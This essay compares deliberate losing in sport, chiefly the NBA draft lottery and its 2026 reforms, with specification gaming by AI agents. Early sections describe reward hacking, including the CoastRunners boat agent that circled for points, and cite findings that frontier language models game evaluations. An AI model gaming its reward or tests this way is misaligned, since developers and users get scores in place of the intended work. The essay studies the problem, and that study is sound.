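# Patching loopholes or redesigning the rules: what strategic losing in sport suggests about specification gaming by AI agents

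## Strategic losing, specification gaming and incentive-compatible rules

Strategic losing means deliberately lowering one's chance of winning a match because the rules make losing more valuable. It is usually called tanking in leagues with a draft, where teams take turns choosing new players each year. Sports economists treat it as an incentive problem. AI researchers study a closely related problem called specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on an objective as written but defeats its purpose.

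The Dallas Mavericks, a National Basketball Association (NBA) team, gave a clear example of strategic losing on 7 April 2023. Dallas could still reach the play-in, the games that settle the last playoff places. But it had traded its first-round draft pick to the New York Knicks with a pick protection, a clause that let Dallas keep the pick if it fell in the top ten. Dallas was tied with that evening's opponent, the Chicago Bulls, for the tenth-best odds in the draft lottery, the weighted random drawing that sets the order of the first picks, so a loss would help it keep the pick. The club left out Kyrie Irving and three other players, used its leading scorer, Luka Dončić, only in the first quarter, and lost 115–112. The defeat eliminated Dallas from playoff contention, and the NBA fined it $750,000, as CNN (2023) reported.

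The league concluded that the organisation had wanted to lose, but it made no finding against the players on the court, who may well have been trying their hardest. The head coach, Jason Kidd, said the owner and the general manager had decided to rest players. A team can therefore lose strategically while its players try to win. The NBA cited both a fairly precise rule, its policy on resting players, and a standard, "conduct detrimental to the league". A standard is a norm stated by its purpose and applied by judgement after the event.

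### The shared structure

The Dallas game involved a designer with a purpose, a proxy, and a participant who optimised the proxy. A proxy is what a rule measures and rewards in place of what its designer wants. The NBA wants to help weak teams but cannot observe weakness directly, so it uses wins and losses as a proxy. A club can worsen its record by resting its best players for a game, without becoming any weaker.

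AI developers set up the same arrangement when they train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the classic example, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Its developers wanted it to finish the race. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and they assumed that a high score would go with racing well. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

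In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave the standard account of such behaviour, which faults the specification of the task rather than the learning algorithm. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action in their experiments as specification gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. Reward hacking is specification gaming by an AI system that exploits the reward or test used to train or judge it. Some researchers use that term only for exploits during training, while others also apply it to exploits by a finished model in use. Specification gaming also occurs outside old video games; Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observed it in every frontier language model they tested.

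Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, doubt that the boat agent would have learned to circle if the track had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. They conclude that a designer cannot judge a reward function apart from the environment in which the agent collects the reward. This carries over fairly directly to basketball. Most of Dallas's reason to lose to Chicago lay in a clause of an old trade, so someone who read only the lottery rules would have missed it.

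The other concerns skill. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit where a weaker one would settle for something closer to the intended solution, so a slight error in the specification matters more as algorithms improve. Adam Silver, the NBA's commissioner, describes something similar among clubs in ASAP Sports' transcript *Commissioner Adam Silver Press Conference* (2026). He recalls a time when the partners in the league had an understanding about how to behave, and says that modern analytics have made it "so clear that the incentives are misaligned". The league had long given the best draft position, or the best odds of it, to the clubs with the worst records, so on this account the change was that clubs had become better at calculating.

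### Why a draft favours weak teams

A league could avoid the problem by not rewarding bad records. The reason for rewarding them goes back to American football in the 1930s. According to the NFL's *The History of the Draft*, Bert Bell, co-owner of the Philadelphia Eagles, felt that clubs with less money had little chance of signing the best players. In 1935 he proposed an annual draft to make competition more even and keep every franchise financially viable. The other owners agreed unanimously, and the Eagles chose first when the first draft was held in February 1936.

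That is still the argument for a draft. Lopsided leagues produce dull games, and Silver says the theory behind a draft is to help the worst-performing teams restock so that they can compete. He says the league ultimately wants "parity of opportunity", since some clubs will always have better managers than others.

The designer of a draft wants to send help to the teams that need it and to have every team try to win every game. Tanking damages both aims. Fans can easily see the loss of effort, but the damage to the first aim is less obvious. Banchio and Munro (2021) explain in *Targeting in Tournaments with Dynamic Incentives* that once teams lose on purpose, a bad record is no longer good evidence of need, and help goes to the wrong teams. Silver suspects that this has already happened and, based on conversations with coaches and general managers, doubts that the team with the worst record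 of the thirty is measurably much worse than the one in 22nd place.

The same problem arises outside sport. Banchio and Munro mention consultants who help families qualify for student aid by advising them to take unpaid leave or to buy luxury goods that the forms do not ask about. Their best example comes from the US military academy at West Point, where by tradition the lowest-ranked graduating cadet, known as the Goat, receives a cash prize and an ovation. At least sometimes, the prize has gone to a rather strong student. One graduate of 1973 recalled that candidates for the title had to know the material perfectly to judge exactly how many questions to get wrong.

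### Three ways in which losing can pay

A draft rewards a losing team the following season. In *On the design of multi-stage tournaments when some results are carried over*, Csató (2019) describes this and two other ways a team can gain by losing, drawing on cases that Kendall and Lenten collected in 2017.

| How losing pays | When the gain comes | How certain it is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benefit next season | At the next draft | Depends on the lottery and on the player chosen | Tanking in the NBA |
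| An easier later opponent | In a later round of the same tournament | Only a better chance, since the team must still win that match | Women's doubles badminton, 2012 Olympics |
| A flaw in the rules | At once | Certain to leave the team no worse placed, and better placed if the flaw bites | Barbados against Grenada, 1994 |

In the football match in the last row, a Caribbean Cup qualifier, Barbados had to beat Grenada by two goals. Under an odd rule, a sudden-death goal in extra time counted as two. Barbados was leading by only one goal late in the match, so three minutes before the end of normal time its players deliberately scored an own goal. This levelled the score and brought on extra time, in which a single goal would give Barbados the margin it needed. FIFA, football's world governing body, did not punish Barbados. Csató finds that reasonable, since the players were seeking the best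 result the rules allowed and no third team suffered.

Csató regards flaws of this kind as the most serious because a team can exploit them without risk. They are also the easiest to remove. Nobody intended the rule that made goals count double to encourage own goals, and organisers have not used it since. A draft is harder to fix because the league rewards bad records on purpose.

A designer can respond to an exploit in roughly two ways. The first is a patch, a rule change that blocks or penalises a known exploit but leaves the underlying reward structure in place. In basketball at the 2014 Asian Games, for example, a Philippines player shot at his own basket against Kazakhstan, hoping to force overtime and win by a larger margin. The attempt failed because the international federation's rules don't count a deliberate basket against one's own team. The rule blocks that exploit, but the margin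 of victory still matters and may encourage other odd behaviour.

A redesign changes what is measured or rewarded so that a whole class of exploits no longer benefits the participant. In CoastRunners, deleting the three targets in the lagoon would be a patch, and the agent might then find another loop. Rewarding the agent for its finishing position and ignoring the targets would be a redesign, because circling would then earn nothing. The distinction can be unclear, since a large enough penalty also changes what a participant is rewarded for, but a designer who patches hopes to keep up with the exploits, while one who redesigns hopes to leave none worth finding.

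### The incentive condition

A successful redesign would be incentive-compatible, meaning that the behaviour the designer wants is also each participant's best choice, given stated assumptions about what participants want. Csató's *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* (2020) examines rules under which a team can be strictly better off, without risk, by making less effort. *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* (2026), which proposes a new draft, sets the stricter standard that losing should never maximise a team's expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). A lottery needs this stricter standard because losing to improve one's odds is always a gamble, and a test for guaranteed gains alone would miss nearly all tanking.

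Banchio and Munro turned the expected-value version into a formula for a league with playoffs and a draft. Take one team before one game. Write p(W) for its chance of reaching the playoffs if it wins and p(L) for its chance if it loses, and write d(W) and d(L) for its chances of receiving the draft pick in the same two cases. Let V be what the playoffs are worth to the team and D what the pick is worth. Winning then has an expected value of p(W) × V + d(W) × D, and losing has one of p(L) × V + d(L) × D. The team does best to try its hardest if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Moving the playoff terms to one side and the draft terms to the other gives:

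**(p(W) − p(L)) × V ≥ (d(L) − d(W)) × D**

A team's gain from winning is the rise in its chance of making the playoffs, times the value of the playoffs. Its gain from losing is the rise in its chance of getting the pick, times the value of the pick. A draft is incentive-compatible in this sense if every team's gain from winning is at least as large as its gain from losing before every game, whatever the results so far.

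For simplicity, the model assumes that effort has no downside in itself and never lowers the chance of winning, that an indifferent team still tries, and that the playoffs are worth at least as much as the pick. It also assumes, when calculating probabilities, that teams will try in their remaining games. Most of these assumptions make it easier for a league's rule to pass. Real effort tires players and risks injuries, so a rule that fails even in the model would probably fail in practice too.

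Now take a team that can no longer reach the playoffs, under the odds that applied to the drafts of 2019 to 2026. Suppose that the last game of the season decides whether it finishes with the fifth-worst record or the fourth-worst. The list in Sports Illustrated gives the fifth-worst team a 10.5% chance of the first pick and the fourth-worst a 12.5% chance. Winning adds nothing to a playoff chance of zero, so the condition reads:

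**0 × V ≥ (0.125 − 0.105) × D, or 0 ≥ 0.02 × D**

It fails whenever the pick has any value. The value the team places on the playoffs, V, makes no difference because it has dropped out. If the first pick were worth, say, $50 million to the club, losing this one game would be worth $1 million. That leaves out the second, third and fourth picks, which the lottery also assigned. Banchio and Munro acknowledge that a win pleases the fans, which is worth something even to a team with nothing left to play for, but it would have to be worth more than the two percentage points gained by losing.

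A team still in contention must also weigh its chance of making the playoffs. If the playoffs and the pick are equally valuable, the same two-percentage-point gain in the lottery doesn't justify losing when a win would raise the team's playoff chance by at least two points. If the playoffs are worth twice as much as the pick, one point is enough. Early in a season, a win in most games easily adds that much. The temptation to lose grows as teams fall out of the playoff race, which is why complaints about tanking are mostly about games in the spring.

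Dallas does not quite fit the pattern. It could still reach the playoffs, so the left-hand side of its inequality was above zero. But the pick protection made the right-hand side unusually large, because the result affected the club's chance of having a first-round pick at all. The club's behaviour suggests that it weighed the two, formally or not, and preferred the pick.

A league can shrink the right-hand side by bringing the odds closer together. The NBA did this in part in 2019, when, according to ESPN, it gave the three worst teams the same 14% chance of the first pick, so that falling from third-worst to worst no longer improved a team's chance. Other teams outside the playoffs could still improve their odds by dropping a place, and the largest gain came from falling from fifth-worst to fourth-worst. To remove all of these gains, the league would have to give every team outside the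 playoffs equal odds. Banchio and Munro proved that no other lottery based only on final rankings can satisfy the condition throughout a season without favouring the better of those teams. But equal odds would give the worst team no more help than a team that missed the playoffs by one game.

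## The NBA's changes to its draft lottery, 1985 to 2026

From 1985 to 1989, the NBA gave every team that missed the playoffs the same chance of the first pick. The league then dropped the rule because it did too little to help the worst teams, and it has been adjusting the odds ever since.

### From a coin flip to flatter odds

Before 1985, a coin flip between the last-placed teams in the league's two conferences decided the first pick. The loser chose second, and the other teams chose in reverse order of their records. Falling from second-last to last in a conference therefore raised a team's chance of the first pick from zero to one half. In 1983–84 the player at stake was Akeem Olajuwon, a star at the University of Houston, and several teams appeared to compete for last place. Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'*, a summary of work by two economists, describes intense scrutiny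 from the press and fans that season. The league responded with a lottery that gave each of the seven teams that missed the playoffs an equal chance of the first pick.

Teams could no longer improve those odds by losing, and the complaints turned to fairness. The best team outside the playoffs was as likely to win the first pick as the worst team, and in several drafts a team other than the worst won it. In 1987 the NBA limited the drawing to the first three picks, so that the worst team would pick no later than fourth. But as the league expanded, more teams entered the lottery, and by 1989 the worst team's chance of choosing first had fallen to 11%, according to Banchio and Munro.

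In 1990 the league began to weight the lottery. It gave eleven of the 66 balls to the worst team, ten to the next, and so on down to one for the best team outside the playoffs. Dropping a place in the standings gave a team one more ball, which raised its chance of the first pick by about 1.5 percentage points. In 1993 the Orlando Magic, who had only just missed the playoffs and held a single ball, won the first pick for the second year running. For 1994 the NBA raised the worst team's chance to 25% and cut that of the best non-playoff team to about half a percent. Finishing last instead of second-last now raised a team's chance by about five points, more than three times as much as before.

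Those odds lasted for 25 drafts, and complaints about deliberate losing returned. Philadelphia fielded deliberately weak teams for several seasons and won only 10 of its 82 games in 2015–16. In 2017 Mark Cuban, then the owner of the Dallas Mavericks, said his team had done everything possible to lose once it was out of the playoff race. For the 2019 draft, the league gave each of the three worst teams a 14% chance of the first pick and used the lottery to assign the first four picks instead of the first three. The worst team's chance of a top-four pick fell from 100% to just over half.

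| Drafts | Method | Worst team's chance of the first pick | Gain from finishing last instead of second-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1984 | Coin flip between the last-placed team in each conference | 50% | 50 points, within a conference |
| 1985–89 | Equal odds | 14%, falling to 11% in 1989 | None |
| 1990–93 | Weighted lottery | 17% | 1.5 points |
| 1994–2018 | Steeper weights | 25% | About 5 points |
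| 2019–26 | Flatter weights | 14% | None |
| 2027–29 | 3-2-1 lottery | 5.4% | None |

The last column can be misleading for 2019 to 2026, because a team in fifth-worst place still gained by falling further in the standings. Over four decades the league has alternated between helping weak teams and discouraging deliberate losses. These goals conflict in any lottery based on final standings, as Banchio and Munro proved.

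### Whether teams lose more when losing pays

The rule changes gave economists something close to an experiment, because the same league played under different rewards for losing. In *Losing to Win*, Taylor and Trogdon (2002) compared three seasons: 1983–84, under the coin flip; 1984–85, under equal odds; and 1989–90, under the first weighted lottery. They estimated each team's chance of winning each game, allowing for venue and both teams' quality, and tested whether teams did worse than expected once they could no longer reach the playoffs.

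In 1983–84 such teams were about two and a half times as likely to lose as playoff-bound teams, according to Baylor University. The ratios it reports must be of odds, not probabilities, since a team that already loses half its games cannot lose two and a half times as many. In an otherwise even game, odds of 2.5 to 1 mean losing about 71% of the time. In 1984–85, with equal lottery odds, the economists found no statistically significant difference. In 1989–90, with the weighted lottery in place, the ratio was back above two.

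The middle season is the most informative. Teams that had missed the playoffs were presumably just as disappointed in 1985 as in 1984, so if disappointment explained the extra losses, they should have continued. The prize was also no less desirable in 1985, because it was Patrick Ewing, one of the most coveted college players of the period. But this is a single season with seven non-playoff teams, each of which played only a few games after elimination, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

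Price, Soebbing and colleagues (2010), in *Tournament Incentives, League Policy, and NBA Team Performance Revisited*, widened the sample to every NBA game from 1977 to 2007. Their fixed-effects model controls for lasting differences between teams and between seasons, so a club with a long history of losing isn't mistaken for one that has just stopped trying. They found that teams were more likely to lose on purpose late in the season in years when the reward for finishing last was greatest. This agrees with the earlier evidence from three seasons and is much stronger.

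Neither study observed intent, however. A regression of this kind estimates a team's strength largely from its record so far. If a team trades away its best players in February, it is weaker in March than its record suggests, and its honest defeats will look like a lack of effort in the model. Injuries have the same effect. Players with nothing left to play for may simply be demoralized.

Fornwagner (2017), in *Incentives to lose revisited*, tried to separate strategic losing from low morale using 26 seasons of the National Hockey League (NHL), which also holds a draft that favours weak teams. Teams that missed the playoffs lost 58.6% of their games before elimination and 64.2% afterwards. With the usual controls, elimination significantly lowered a team's chance of winning in 17 of the 26 seasons. The chance fell by a further 0.6 percentage points with each game played after elimination,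 but low morale could still explain all of these results.

Fornwagner therefore looked at ice time, which coaches control even though players may be discouraged. Fornwagner rated players by their plus-minus score before elimination, which is roughly the goals a player's team scores while he is on the ice minus those it concedes. Before elimination, better players got more ice time. By the published estimates, a player one standard deviation above the average played about 21 seconds more per game. After elimination, that advantage disappeared, and he played about three seconds less. Teams also made slightly fewer substitutions after elimination, about 379 a game compared with 384 before, and fewer substitutions were associated with a lower chance of winning.

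This is good evidence that coaches and managers changed what they did, and it fits the Dallas case, but it doesn't prove that they wanted to lose. A coach with no playoff place to chase has sound reasons to rest a star with a sore knee and see what a 20-year-old can do. The draft reduces the downside of those choices, and an outsider would struggle to tell development from tanking in any one game.

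### Whether flatter odds helped

Schmidt (2024), in *On the Incentive Structure of Tournaments*, tested the NBA's 2019 change by comparing the season before it with the first season under it. For each game, Schmidt simulated many ways of dividing the playing time among the players available that night, and used how the score moved with different players on the court to estimate how well each would have worked. Schmidt then measured how far the team's actual division of playing time fell short of the best one. Selling a player or losing one to injury doesn't count against a team, because the comparison covers only the players it had.

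After the middle of the 2017–18 season, the six worst teams fielded line-ups further from their best. The pattern was stronger in away games, which makes sense if clubs worry about annoying their own ticket-holders. It disappeared in 2018–19. A weaker draft class doesn't explain the change, since Schmidt's forecasts rated the 2019 class above the 2018 class, with Zion Williamson and Ja Morant well ahead of anyone from the year before.

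The study's main strength is that it assesses line-ups against the players available, but this means it can miss tanking through player absences. If a club declares a healthy star unfit, he no longer counts as available, and the remaining line-up can look perfectly efficient. The method would have missed the absences that Dallas arranged against Chicago in 2023. Two seasons of data are too few to show whether the 2019 change reduced tanking or moved some of it from the coach's rotation to the injury list.

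Evidence from other leagues is less encouraging. The NHL flattened its lottery for 2015, cutting the last-placed team's chance from 25% to 20%. Fornwagner found that elimination from the playoffs lowered a team's chance of winning a game by 25.5 percentage points that season, the largest effect in the sample. In *Tournament incentives and performance*, Hill studied the 2000 to 2019 seasons of the WNBA, the women's league, and found evidence of tanking mainly after 2015, when the league changed its lottery to reduce tanking.

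I doubt that flatter odds caused either result on their own.

 

Connor McDavid, whom scouts had followed for years, was the top prospect in the 2015 hockey draft, and a club might well have been willing to lose for even a smaller chance of getting him. Flatter odds shrink d(L) − d(W) in the incentive condition, but the league cannot control D, the value of the pick, which changes every year with the crop of players. Flatter odds also give more teams a realistic chance at the pick, so they can tempt more teams to lose, though less strongly. For that reason Fornwagner declined to rank the NHL's successive lotteries by how strongly they encouraged losing.

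### The 2025–26 season

Even if the 2019 odds discouraged deliberate losing at first, they failed to prevent it in 2025–26, ahead of an unusually strong draft. Washington, Indiana, Memphis, Brooklyn and Utah each won fewer than 18% of their games after the All-Star break in February. No earlier season had as many teams with records that poor after the break, according to WCCB Charlotte's *NBA’s board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026). Washington later won the lottery.

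It is not clear from those records how many of the defeats were deliberate, but Utah's motive was clear, because too many wins would have put its top-eight pick at risk. The NBA fined the club for keeping two leading players out of the fourth quarter in two games, though Utah won one of them. During the season Silver promised to fix the problem, "full stop".

The league office put three proposals to the clubs in March, combined parts of them in April, and won approval in May by 29 votes to 1. The league had already changed the lottery about half a dozen times in roughly 40 years, according to an Associated Press report carried by WCCB Charlotte. None of those changes had shifted the odds against the worst teams as much as this one.

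### The 3-2-1 lottery

The new lottery is named after the number of balls a team can hold. Sporty's *NBA approves draft lottery changes in effort to curtail tanking* reports a total of 37 balls for 16 teams, up from 14 teams under the old rules.

| Finish | Teams | Balls each | Chance of the first pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 3 | 2 | 5.4% |
| Next seven teams outside the play-in | 7 | 3 | 8.1% |
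| 9th and 10th in each conference | 4 | 2 | 5.4% |
| Loser of each play-in game between 7th and 8th | 2 | 1 | 2.7% |

Losing no longer improves these odds for a team that is already out of the running for the play-in. The fifth-worst and fourth-worst teams each have three balls, so dropping from fifth-worst to fourth-worst no longer gains a team two percentage points, as it did under the previous rules. If the fourth-worst team falls to third-worst, it loses a ball. The order of the three worst teams makes no difference.

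The NBA will also draw for all 16 places. It used to draw for only four and fill the rest in reverse order of record, so a bad team that wasn't drawn still picked fairly early. Under the new rules, the three worst teams can fall as far as 12th and the others as far as 16th. The first 16 picks of the second round will reverse the first-round order, which slightly compensates teams that had bad luck in the drawing.

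Several other rules deal with particular exploits. No team may win the first pick two years running or receive a top-five pick three years running. The top-five limit would have stopped Philadelphia from picking in the top three in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The limit still applies to a pick after a trade, and the 2025 and 2026 drafts count towards it. Hoops Rumors suggests that this explains the one vote against the plan. Memphis had acquired the rights to Utah's 2027 pick, which can now come no higher than sixth because Utah picked fifth in 2025 and second in 2026.

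Teams also may not protect a traded pick in the range from 12th to 15th. Without this ban, a club that had traded its pick but protected it through 12th place could exploit the new floor by finishing among the three worst, which would guarantee that it kept the pick. According to TSN's *NBA's BOG votes to expand lottery, addresses tanking problem*, existing protections remain in force, so the ban closes this route only for new trades. The league office also gained wider powers to punish tanking. The arrangement expires after the 2029 draft unless the clubs vote to extend it.

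In the terms used for AI systems, the 3-2-1 lottery is part redesign and part patch. It is a redesign for teams at the bottom because it removes the reward for a worse record. The limits on protections and repeated picks are patches. The drawback of the redesign is that the worst team in the league has a smaller chance of the first pick than a team that finished nine places above it.

### The step from tenth to eleventh

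A team can still gain a ball by losing at one place in the standings, between 10th and 11th in its conference. The top six teams in each conference go straight to the playoffs, and those in 7th to 10th enter the play-in. The 7th-placed team plays the 8th, and the winner reaches the playoffs. The 9th plays the 10th, and the winner plays the loser of the first game for the last playoff spot. A team in 10th must therefore win twice to reach the playoffs. If it slips to 11th, it loses that chance but goes from two balls to three, provided it isn't among the three worst teams.

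Suppose that the last game of the season decides between the two places. Let q be the team's chance of getting through the play-in from 10th. As before, V is the value of reaching the playoffs and D the value of the pick. Winning raises the playoff chance by q, and losing raises the chance of the first pick by one ball in 37. Losing pays when:

**(1/37) × D > q × V, or D/V > 37 × q**

If both play-in games are even, q is one quarter, and the first pick must be worth more than 9.25 times as much as a playoff place before losing is the better choice. That margin seems safe for an evenly matched team, but it shrinks quickly for a weaker one, and a team in 10th plays both games away from home.

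The extra ball also improves the team's chance of the second and third picks. Ignoring the limits on repeated picks, it raises the chance of a top-three pick from about 16.5% to about 24%. The last column below applies to a team that values those three picks equally.

| Chance of winning each play-in game | Chance of reaching the playoffs | Ratio needed if only the first pick matters | Ratio needed if any top-three pick will do |
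|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 16% | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 9% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 4% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

This calculation keeps the earlier assumption that the first pick is worth $50 million to a club. Counting only the value of that pick, a club with an even chance of winning each game gains by losing if a playoff place is worth less than about $5.4 million. If the club has a 30% chance of winning each game, the threshold rises to about $15 million.

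Banchio and Munro assumed that the playoffs are worth at least as much as the first pick. If so, and counting only the first pick, dropping to 11th benefits a team only when its chance of getting through the play-in is below 2.7%. But the assumption is weakest here, because the last team into the playoffs faces the best team in its conference and usually loses in the first round, whereas a first pick can change a club's fortunes for a decade. It seems quite possible that, for some clubs in some years, the pick is worth two or three times as much as the playoffs.

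The calculation also depends on whether a 9th- or 10th-placed team keeps its lottery balls if it wins its way into the playoffs. If it lost them, it would have a reason to lose in the play-in as well. It appears to keep them. TSN reports that the lottery includes the eighth seed in each conference's playoffs, and the total reaches 16 teams only if those that later qualify are counted: ten miss the play-in, four finish 9th or 10th, and two lose the games between 7th and 8th. Under the previous rules, a team that reached the playoffs dropped out of the lottery, so the new rules remove a reason to lose at this stage.

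Dropping from 8th to 9th is much less attractive. If teams are equally likely to win each play-in game, the drop cuts a team's playoff chance from 75% to 25% and gains it an average of one and a half lottery balls. It would be worthwhile only if the first pick were worth more than twelve times as much as a playoff place.

Basketball writers noticed the step between 10th and 11th before the season began. In *Watching for drop-outs*, Ziller (2026) predicted that tanking would "shift higher up the standings", and pointed out that teams had already abandoned the play-in race to keep protected picks, as Dallas did. But Amico (2026), in *NBA’s new lottery gives teams reason to compete*, saw few reasons for teams to game the new rules. The arithmetic supports Amico for most of the table and Ziller for the few teams near 10th place late in the season. Tempting only those few to lose is an improvement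 on a rule that tempted half the lottery teams, but they are also better teams, with more fans still hoping for a playoff place.

### The first quarter of 2026–27

Engelmann (2026), an analyst who has worked for two NBA clubs, wrote on 1 December in *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline* that more teams seemed to be trying to win than in recent years. Engelmann thinks 11th in the conference is the best finish for a team that misses the playoffs, and expects the new rules to change which players clubs are willing to trade away before the February deadline.

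The standings don't yet show much change. About a quarter of the way through the season, seven teams were on pace for 25 wins or fewer, the same number as at roughly that point a year earlier, and five of them were the same teams (Ziller, 2026, *The Zone of Shame consumes all*). The "Zone of Shame" is Ziller's name for the bottom three places.

This count is weak evidence about the lottery either way. Tanking mostly happens after the New Year, so a comparison of two Decembers would miss most of it. Clubs that spent previous seasons selling their best players also can't become good in one autumn, even if they now want to win. If anything, the overlap suggests that many of these teams really are weak, which is a problem for a rule that gives the weakest of them worse odds.

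Some clubs have no reason to respond. Brooklyn, with 6 wins and 15 defeats, does not control its own 2027 pick, so it loses nothing by finishing in the bottom three. New Orleans keeps its pick only if it lands in the top four, and Ziller notes that the club might prefer to hand the pick over this year if it thinks the draft class is poor.

Trades also send the lottery's help to strong teams. *Rockets, tied for NBA's best record, have highest odds for No. 1* (Amico, 2026) reported that on 2 December the Houston Rockets were tied for the best record in the league and had the best chance of the first pick, at 18.8%. Houston owns Phoenix's pick and can swap picks with Brooklyn, and both teams were then in the band with three balls. Six balls out of 37 would give 16.2%. The reported 18.8% matches six out of 32, the number left if Washington and Utah, both barred from the first pick in 2027, hold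 the other five. Three weeks earlier, FanSided's *NBA Draft Lottery odds today put Rockets in control* (2026) had named Oklahoma City, Memphis and Charlotte alongside Houston as the teams best placed for the lottery.

This problem is older than the 3-2-1 lottery, since clubs have always been free to trade picks. It makes the new rules harder to judge because a club's incentive to lose depends on which picks it owns and on what terms. Zhou and Guan (2026), in *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics*, propose a better test than counting bad teams. Before each game, researchers would calculate how much a defeat would add to the value of a club's own draft picks, then see whether clubs with more to gain field weaker line-ups. As a check, they would look for the same pattern on dates and at places in the standings where the rules had not changed. Nobody can run the test properly until the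 spring, when the race for 10th place begins to matter.

### The case for changing the rules in steps

The league had a reasonable case for not settling on the solution that can look obvious after 40 years of changes. Its boldest change was the equal lottery of 1985, and Taylor and Trogdon's evidence suggests that it did what the league wanted on the court. The league still gave it up after five drafts because it sent too many good players to the wrong teams, which shows that a rule can create sound incentives and still defeat the purpose of having a draft.

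Clubs also trade picks years ahead, expecting the rules to stay roughly the same. Any large change immediately moves value between them, as Memphis found, and the clubs have to vote for it. Silver called it a decision for the owners, with consequences for business, basketball and integrity. A more thorough alternative, a system of "draft credits", is already under discussion, but TSN reports that it would need a great deal of work and study first. The expiry date gives the league time for that work and falls when its labour agreement with the players can also be reopened.

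Schmidt found less manipulation of line-ups in the first season after the 2019 change, which is some evidence that a modest step can help. The weakness of this approach is that the league learns slowly from it. Each season provides only one draft class, one set of traded picks and a handful of teams near any boundary, and clubs adapt while the league waits for results. The 2019 odds looked like a success after one season but had become untenable by the eighth. The 3-2-1 lottery will have been used for three drafts when the owners must decide what to do about 2030.

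## Why final standings cannot both help weak teams and reward every win

No lottery the owners choose for 2030 can depend only on the final standings, give worse teams better odds and also ensure that a team never gains by losing. Banchio and Munro proved this in 2021. Their short proof also suggests where a league might look for a solution.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses the model behind the incentive condition and starts from three requirements:

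- A team's odds of getting the pick depend only on its final rank.
- The odds never fall as the rank gets worse.
- No team ever gains by losing a game, whatever the results so far.

If all three hold, every team that misses the playoffs must have the same odds.

A league of three teams is enough to show why. Suppose the top team makes the playoffs and the other two enter a lottery for one draft pick, where the third-place team has a 60% chance of winning and the second-place team has 40%. Team A has five wins and has secured the playoff place. Teams B and C have two wins each and play each other in the last game of the season. The winner will finish second and the loser third.

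B has no chance of the playoffs whether it wins or loses, but its chance of the pick is 40% if it wins and 60% if it loses. At the earlier figure of $50 million for a first pick, losing is worth $10 million more than winning. C faces the same choice, so both teams want to lose the same game.

Chances of 55% and 45% would halve the reward for losing but not remove it. If the league gave third place the smaller chance, both teams would try to win, but the better team would get more help. Only a 50–50 split avoids both problems.

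The general proof repeats this comparison down the table:

1. Take any two neighbouring places outside the playoffs.
2. Find a point in some possible season when a team that can no longer reach the playoffs plays a game that decides which of the two places it gets.
3. Winning cannot improve that team's playoff chance, so it will try only if the lower place has no better odds than the upper one.
4. The league wants to favour weaker teams, so the lower place cannot have worse odds either. The two must be equal.
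5. Repeat this for every pair of neighbours. With 14 teams outside the playoffs, 13 comparisons make all 14 odds equal.

The second step assumes that such a game is possible, though it need not happen every year. Banchio and Munro call this assumption non-degeneracy. As before, the result does not depend on the value of the playoffs, so a league cannot avoid it by making them more lucrative.

The result is this strict because the model gives an eliminated team no benefit from a win. Suppose instead that each win is worth $500,000 in ticket sales and goodwill, and the first pick is worth $50 million. The league could then raise the odds by one percentage point per place without giving teams a reason to lose just to drop one place. Over 14 teams, that would give the worst team about 13.6% and the best about 0.6%, close to the top and bottom of the NBA's odds from 2019 to 2026. But losing could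 still be worthwhile, because one defeat can drop a team several places when the standings are tight, and the NBA's lottery also decided other valuable picks. So a league can favour weak teams a little, but how much depends on how highly clubs value a win after elimination.

*A No-Tanking Draft Allocation Policy*, an earlier conference summary by Munro and Banchio, stated more broadly that any lottery based on final rankings gives some team a reason to lose if it treats non-playoff teams unequally. The 2021 version adds an exception for lotteries that favour the better non-playoff teams, which give no team a reason to lose provided the playoffs are worth at least as much as the pick. The 3-2-1 lottery relies on this exception for its three worst teams.

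### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to rules based on final rank. It allows a league to give different odds to two teams that both finish with 30 wins, one after a terrible start and the other after a terrible finish. A league can also use results from other seasons, as *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* proposes. In an example from Banchio and Munro, Stanford's business school began using three years of students' income and asset data to set their financial aid, which makes it less useful to hide money just before enrolling.

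The order of results matters because results from before a team drops out of the playoff race are fairly reliable evidence of its strength. But a league that ignores late-season results has less evidence of which team is worst.

### Odds that freeze during the season

Banchio and Munro designed a lottery that uses results for as long as it can trust them. It works as follows:

1. Before the season, the league sets each team's lottery odds equal to its chance of finishing last. With 30 equal teams, each starts at 3.3%.
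2. After every game, the league recalculates those chances from the results so far and adjusts the odds to match.
3. Before every game, it checks whether both teams meet the incentive condition.
4. The first time any team fails the check, the league freezes every team's odds.
5. At the end of the season, it holds the lottery with the frozen odds.

Suppose a win would add two percentage points to a team's playoff chance and a loss would add five to its lottery odds. If making the playoffs is worth ten times as much as the pick, a win counts for 20 and a loss for 5, so the lottery odds keep changing. If it is worth only twice as much, a win counts for 4 and a loss for 5, so the lottery odds freeze.

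No team gains by losing under this rule. For every game before the freeze, the league has checked that losing would not help. After the freeze, a loss cannot change the odds, but a win may still help a team reach the playoffs. Checking one game at a time is enough because the odds are forecasts. If every team tries to win, a team's odds today equal the average of its possible odds tomorrow, so no team can expect its odds to improve.

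Banchio and Munro also proved that no rule that stops using results at the same moment comes closer, on average, to giving the last-placed team the pick. A better rule can exist, one that responds less to early games so that it can also use later ones. But to find it, the league would have to work through every possible sequence of results, and a 1,230-game NBA season has 2 to the power of 1,230 of them.

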